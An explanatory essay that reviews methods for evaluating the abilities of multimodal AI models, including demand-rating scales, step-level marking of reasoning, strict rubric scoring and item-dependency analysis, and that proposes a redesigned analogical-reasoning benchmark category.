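*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaced category labels with ratings. Its method, ADeLe, rates each item from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual an item is and how long it takes. A later version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

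Version 1.0 of the scales covers only text, but the idea extends easily to pictures. Here are some invented ratings:

| | Visual detail | Knowledge | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands of the armadillo and Kevlar puzzle | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Demands of the same puzzle with small, blurry pictures | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Abilities of one model | 3 | 4 | 4 |

This model should usually solve the clear version and fail the blurry one, because its only weakness is perceiving fine detail. A single "analogy" label would hide the difference. Several labels, as in MERA Multi, would show that both versions require perception, but not how much each one requires.

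The team estimates a model's ability on one scale by calculating its success rate at each demand level, using only items whose other demands are no higher than that level. They fit an S-shaped curve to these rates and take the level where it crosses 50% as the ability. Llama-3.1-405B had an estimated ability of 4.3 for natural science and answered 62% of the relevant items correctly. If a designer added hundreds of copies of the hardest items, its average would fall below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3. Radar charts of average scores, like those in MM-OPERA, change whenever the difficulty of a category's items changes.

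The estimates are less certain for the strongest models, which pass more than half of the hardest items on some scales, so their abilities on those scales lie beyond the range of the data. The team also adds an artificial point to each curve, with zero success at level 20, and gives it half the total weight.

GPT-4o produced 289,944 ratings of 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. Its agreement with the consensus of five people averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. A simple statistical model then used the ratings to predict whether each of 15 language models would answer an item correctly. Its average AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new tasks, at 0.79.

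These are good results, but they don't show that models have 18 separate abilities. Six scales predicted success about as well as the full set. The scale that includes analogy, "Conceptualisation, Learning and Abstraction", is also one of the least distinct. Both of the correlations above 0.8 between scales involved it, and it was closely related to logical reasoning. Zhou and colleagues note that such correlations depend on which benchmarks they chose. A better test would use items written to require a lot of analogy but little logic, and the reverse.

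The ratings are already useful for checking benchmarks. For example, one civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning was also rated as considerably demanding on nearly every other scale. Picture items would need new scales for perception and probably human raters, since a model that misreads a picture may also misjudge how hard it is to read.

### Ninety-one subskills in three layers

The quality of demand ratings depends on the list of abilities they cover. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) offers a much longer list, with 91 subskills in 14 domains, taken mostly from research on human cognition. The domains form three layers. Perception, attention and memory make up the lowest layer, the middle layer includes reasoning, emotion and language, and the top layer includes planning, creativity and moral reasoning. The paper counts analogy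 as a kind of reasoning, alongside deduction, whereas ADeLe groups analogy with learning and gives logic its own scale.

The layers are meant to work roughly as stages, with lower abilities supporting higher ones. Fang and colleagues based the order on how children develop and on which abilities seem to draw on others. They explicitly call these relations hypotheses and haven't tested them in models. One test they suggest is to train a lower ability and see whether a higher one improves. The training experiment in *VCU-Bridge* was a small test of this kind, and adding lower-level questions made almost no difference.

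Three language models classified 15,934 research papers, and a fourth settled disagreements. About 12% of the papers studied perception directly. Perception and reasoning were both subjects of 557 papers, about a third more than expected if the topics were unrelated. This overlap shows that researchers tend to study the two together, but it isn't evidence of how the abilities are related inside a model.

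The list of 91 subskills works best as a checklist of what else an item might require. Scoring each subskill separately with 125 items would take 11,375 items. The labels may also be less reliable for subskills than for domains. Two experts who labelled 50 papers reached a kappa of 0.70, but that figure covers only the 14 domains.

### Marking the steps of an answer

A designer can look for the point where an answer went wrong instead of rating items. *MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,340 questions from eight existing benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out the steps each question requires, and people spent about 120 hours correcting them. Each step counts as knowledge, perception, reasoning or a combination. Recognising the Eiffel Tower, for example, counts as both perception and knowledge. An LLM judge compares a model's written reasoning with these steps and marks what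 is missing or made up.

| Model | Right answers | Knowledge steps | Perception steps | Reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.6% | 78.7 | 69.3 | 75.0 |
| GLM-4.5V | 63.1% | 64.5 | 57.2 | 63.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.2% | 77.4 | 70.1 | 69.8 |

Claude and Qwen, both from 2025, had similar scores for knowledge and perception, but Claude scored five points lower on reasoning. That could explain much of the gap in how many answers they got right. This explanation is less convincing because GLM-4.5V got slightly more answers right than Claude despite scoring much lower on all three kinds of step.

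Across the models, fewer than 15% of right answers came with made-up content in the reasoning, compared with over 30% of wrong answers. Perception errors were the most common, but reasoning errors were more closely associated with wrong answers. The marking scheme probably creates some of that association, because every question has nine reasoning points that are awarded if the reasoning is enough to support the final answer, and a model that answers wrongly will often lose them.

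It is also unclear whether the written steps show how a model reached its answer. A right answer after a faulty step doesn't settle this. A model that miscounts an armadillo's plates may still connect them with protection, because the exact count doesn't matter, or it may have found the link in some other way and then written a plausible explanation. The problem is worse for GPT-5, o3 and the two Gemini models, because their developers hide the original reasoning. The team asked these models to write out steps in their answers instead, and compared those explanations with other models' raw reasoning.

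Editing the steps would be a better test. Suppose a model writes that the second picture shows a woven cloth, and a researcher changes this to "a sheet of paper" and lets the model continue. If the model still answers "protection", that step probably didn't produce the answer. Without such tests, step labels are useful for finding likely causes of failure, but a developer should confirm those causes before retraining part of a model.

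### Requiring several facts at once

An average can also hide errors that make an answer useless, such as one wrong digit in a financial table. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptionRubrics*, therefore mark some facts as essential. A model describes one of 1,038 crowded or detailed images, and an LLM judge checks the description against about four essential facts and six details that models often get wrong. The score is

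S = G × (details right / all details),

where G is 1 if every essential fact is right and 0 otherwise.

The best of 25 models, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, scored 70.1%, while GPT-4o scored 12.6%. Models passed most individual checks but got all the essential facts right much less often. Wei and colleagues call this a "Reliability Gap" and see it as a lack of consistent perception. Simple arithmetic predicts such a gap even if a model's errors on different facts are unrelated:

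| Chance of passing each check | Chance of passing all four | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 46 points |
| 90% | 66% | 24 points |
| 98% | 92% | 6 points |

The team also found that the gap narrows for stronger models, as the arithmetic predicts. To show that models have particular trouble keeping track of several facts at once, researchers would need to find an all-correct rate lower than the separate pass rates predict.

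Strict scoring still makes sense when users need every fact to be right. The ranking also matched human preferences for all five models the team could compare, while the rankings from two older captioning benchmarks did not. But the number of essential facts has to be similar across categories, or the category with more of them would look like a weakness. A model that passes 90% of checks will get three out of three right 73% of the time, but six out of six only 53% of the time.

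### Checking what each item depends on

Even when its answers are marked well, a category can include items that don't test what they should. To judge items, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (October 2026) first estimate how much information about the answer is in the picture, in the question, in both or only in their combination. They then test 14 models on each complete item, and again without the question, without the picture, and with only the answer options. An item response model starts from the first estimate and adjusts it to fit the models' answers.

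The result is a predicted success rate for each condition, from which the method calculates four scores. The highest score determines the item's label. This table uses invented success rates for two items. The first asks about the colour of a car, and its rates are 25% from the options, 30% from the picture, 35% from the question and 85% from everything. The second asks about the capital of Wyoming and includes a map that highlights the state. Its rates, in the same order, are 25%, 70%, 90% and 92%.

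| What the item depends on | Calculation | Car | Wyoming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either picture or question | Lower of the picture and question rates, minus the options rate | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Mainly the picture | Picture rate minus the higher of the question and options rates | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| Mainly the question | Question rate minus the higher of the picture and options rates | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Picture and question together | Complete rate minus the higher of the picture and question rates | 0.50 | 0.02 |

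A model can answer the Wyoming item from the question, by knowing the capital, or from the map, by matching the highlighted state to one of the cities. The item is one of the team's own examples, and their method also classifies either source as sufficient.

The method reached 61% agreement with human labels, partly because it combines the two kinds of evidence. The best method that used only models' answers reached 56%, and one that used only the item's content reached 35%. The combined method also remained fairly stable with only four or six models. But its labels depend on what those models can do. If none of them can read molecular diagrams, for example, the method can misjudge what a chemistry item requires. Testing each item four times on many models also takes more computation than a simple run without the picture.

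These labels don't distinguish perception from conception, and neither do the four parts of ability in Uebayashi and colleagues' method. If every analogy item has the same question, such as what connects two pictures, removing that question changes very little, so a good item may depend "mainly on the picture". Designers can use the method to find suspicious items, but they must still decide which ability the remaining ones test.

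### Redesigning an analogy category

A designer could combine the more practical parts of these methods in a new "analogical reasoning" category. The designer would first define the category narrowly, as items that require the solver to find the relation between two pictured things and apply it to a third. For example, the pictures might show a bird, a nest and a bee, and the answer would be a hive. Items that a model can solve from a shared colour or theme wouldn't qualify. The relations should vary, from where animals live to what tools work on, and require only everyday knowledge.

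The designer also chooses the category most likely to measure the same thing, which here is functional links. In this category, the model is shown an object, such as a candle, and has to name another that does the same job, such as a light bulb.

Two people independently label all the items from both categories in random order, without knowing the intended labels. The designer keeps the items on which they agree and rewrites the definitions if their agreement (kappa) is below 0.7. AI models could provide further labels. *OmniTaskonomy* (2026) used three models to label the visual ability each item requires, shuffled the list of abilities for each model and hid each model's labels from the others. It also told the models which benchmark and subcategory each item came from. The designer should leave this information out, because it could make the labels agree.

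Each category has 400 items, half randomly assigned to multiple choice and half to free response. With 400 items, a category score near 60% has a margin of error of about 5 points. No item appears in both formats, because shared items would make scores in the two formats agree more closely.

A **perception control** is a second question that the model answers for each item, about the same pictures and in the same format. It tests only what the model must recognise to solve the puzzle. For example, the model has to recognise a bee, because mistaking it for a fly would spoil the analogy, but it doesn't have to name a bird's species.

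**Image-free baseline.** Every model also attempts the items without pictures. From the options "hive", "flower", "honey" and "wasp", a model can infer that the puzzle is about bees, so some models will do better than chance. Before the main test, the designer tries the items without pictures on six other models and replaces any item that at least five of them solve. If those models were only guessing, the designer would replace only about one of the 200 multiple-choice analogy items.

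The category then has four scores instead of one. In this invented example, two models solve the same share of the puzzles for different reasons:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy items | 62% | 62% |
| Analogy items without pictures | 27% | 41% |
| Perception controls | 70% | 93% |
| Analogy items where the model passed the control | 79% | 64% |

Model A mostly needs better perception. Model B's perception is good, but it often misses the analogy and may get some of its right answers from the answer options. The last row covers somewhat different items for each model, so the designer should also compare the models on the items where both passed the control.

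**A rule for merging.** Before testing, the designer states what result would end the separate analogy score. At least 60 models from many developers take the test, which requires about 144,000 answers, including the controls and the runs without pictures. The designer then applies Campbell and Fiske's test, checking whether scores agree better within a category than between the two. Here are two possible results:

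| Scores compared, always in different formats | Separate | Merge |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy with analogy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Functional links with functional links | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Analogy with functional links, on average | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Advantage of the same category, with 95% interval | 0.19 (0.08 to 0.30) | 0.02 (−0.04 to 0.08) |

The designer merges the categories if the whole interval for the advantage is below 0.10. An interval from −0.05 to 0.25 would mean the test needs more models. After merging the categories, the designer reports one score for all 800 items, under a broader name such as "relations between objects", and keeps the two labels to check coverage.
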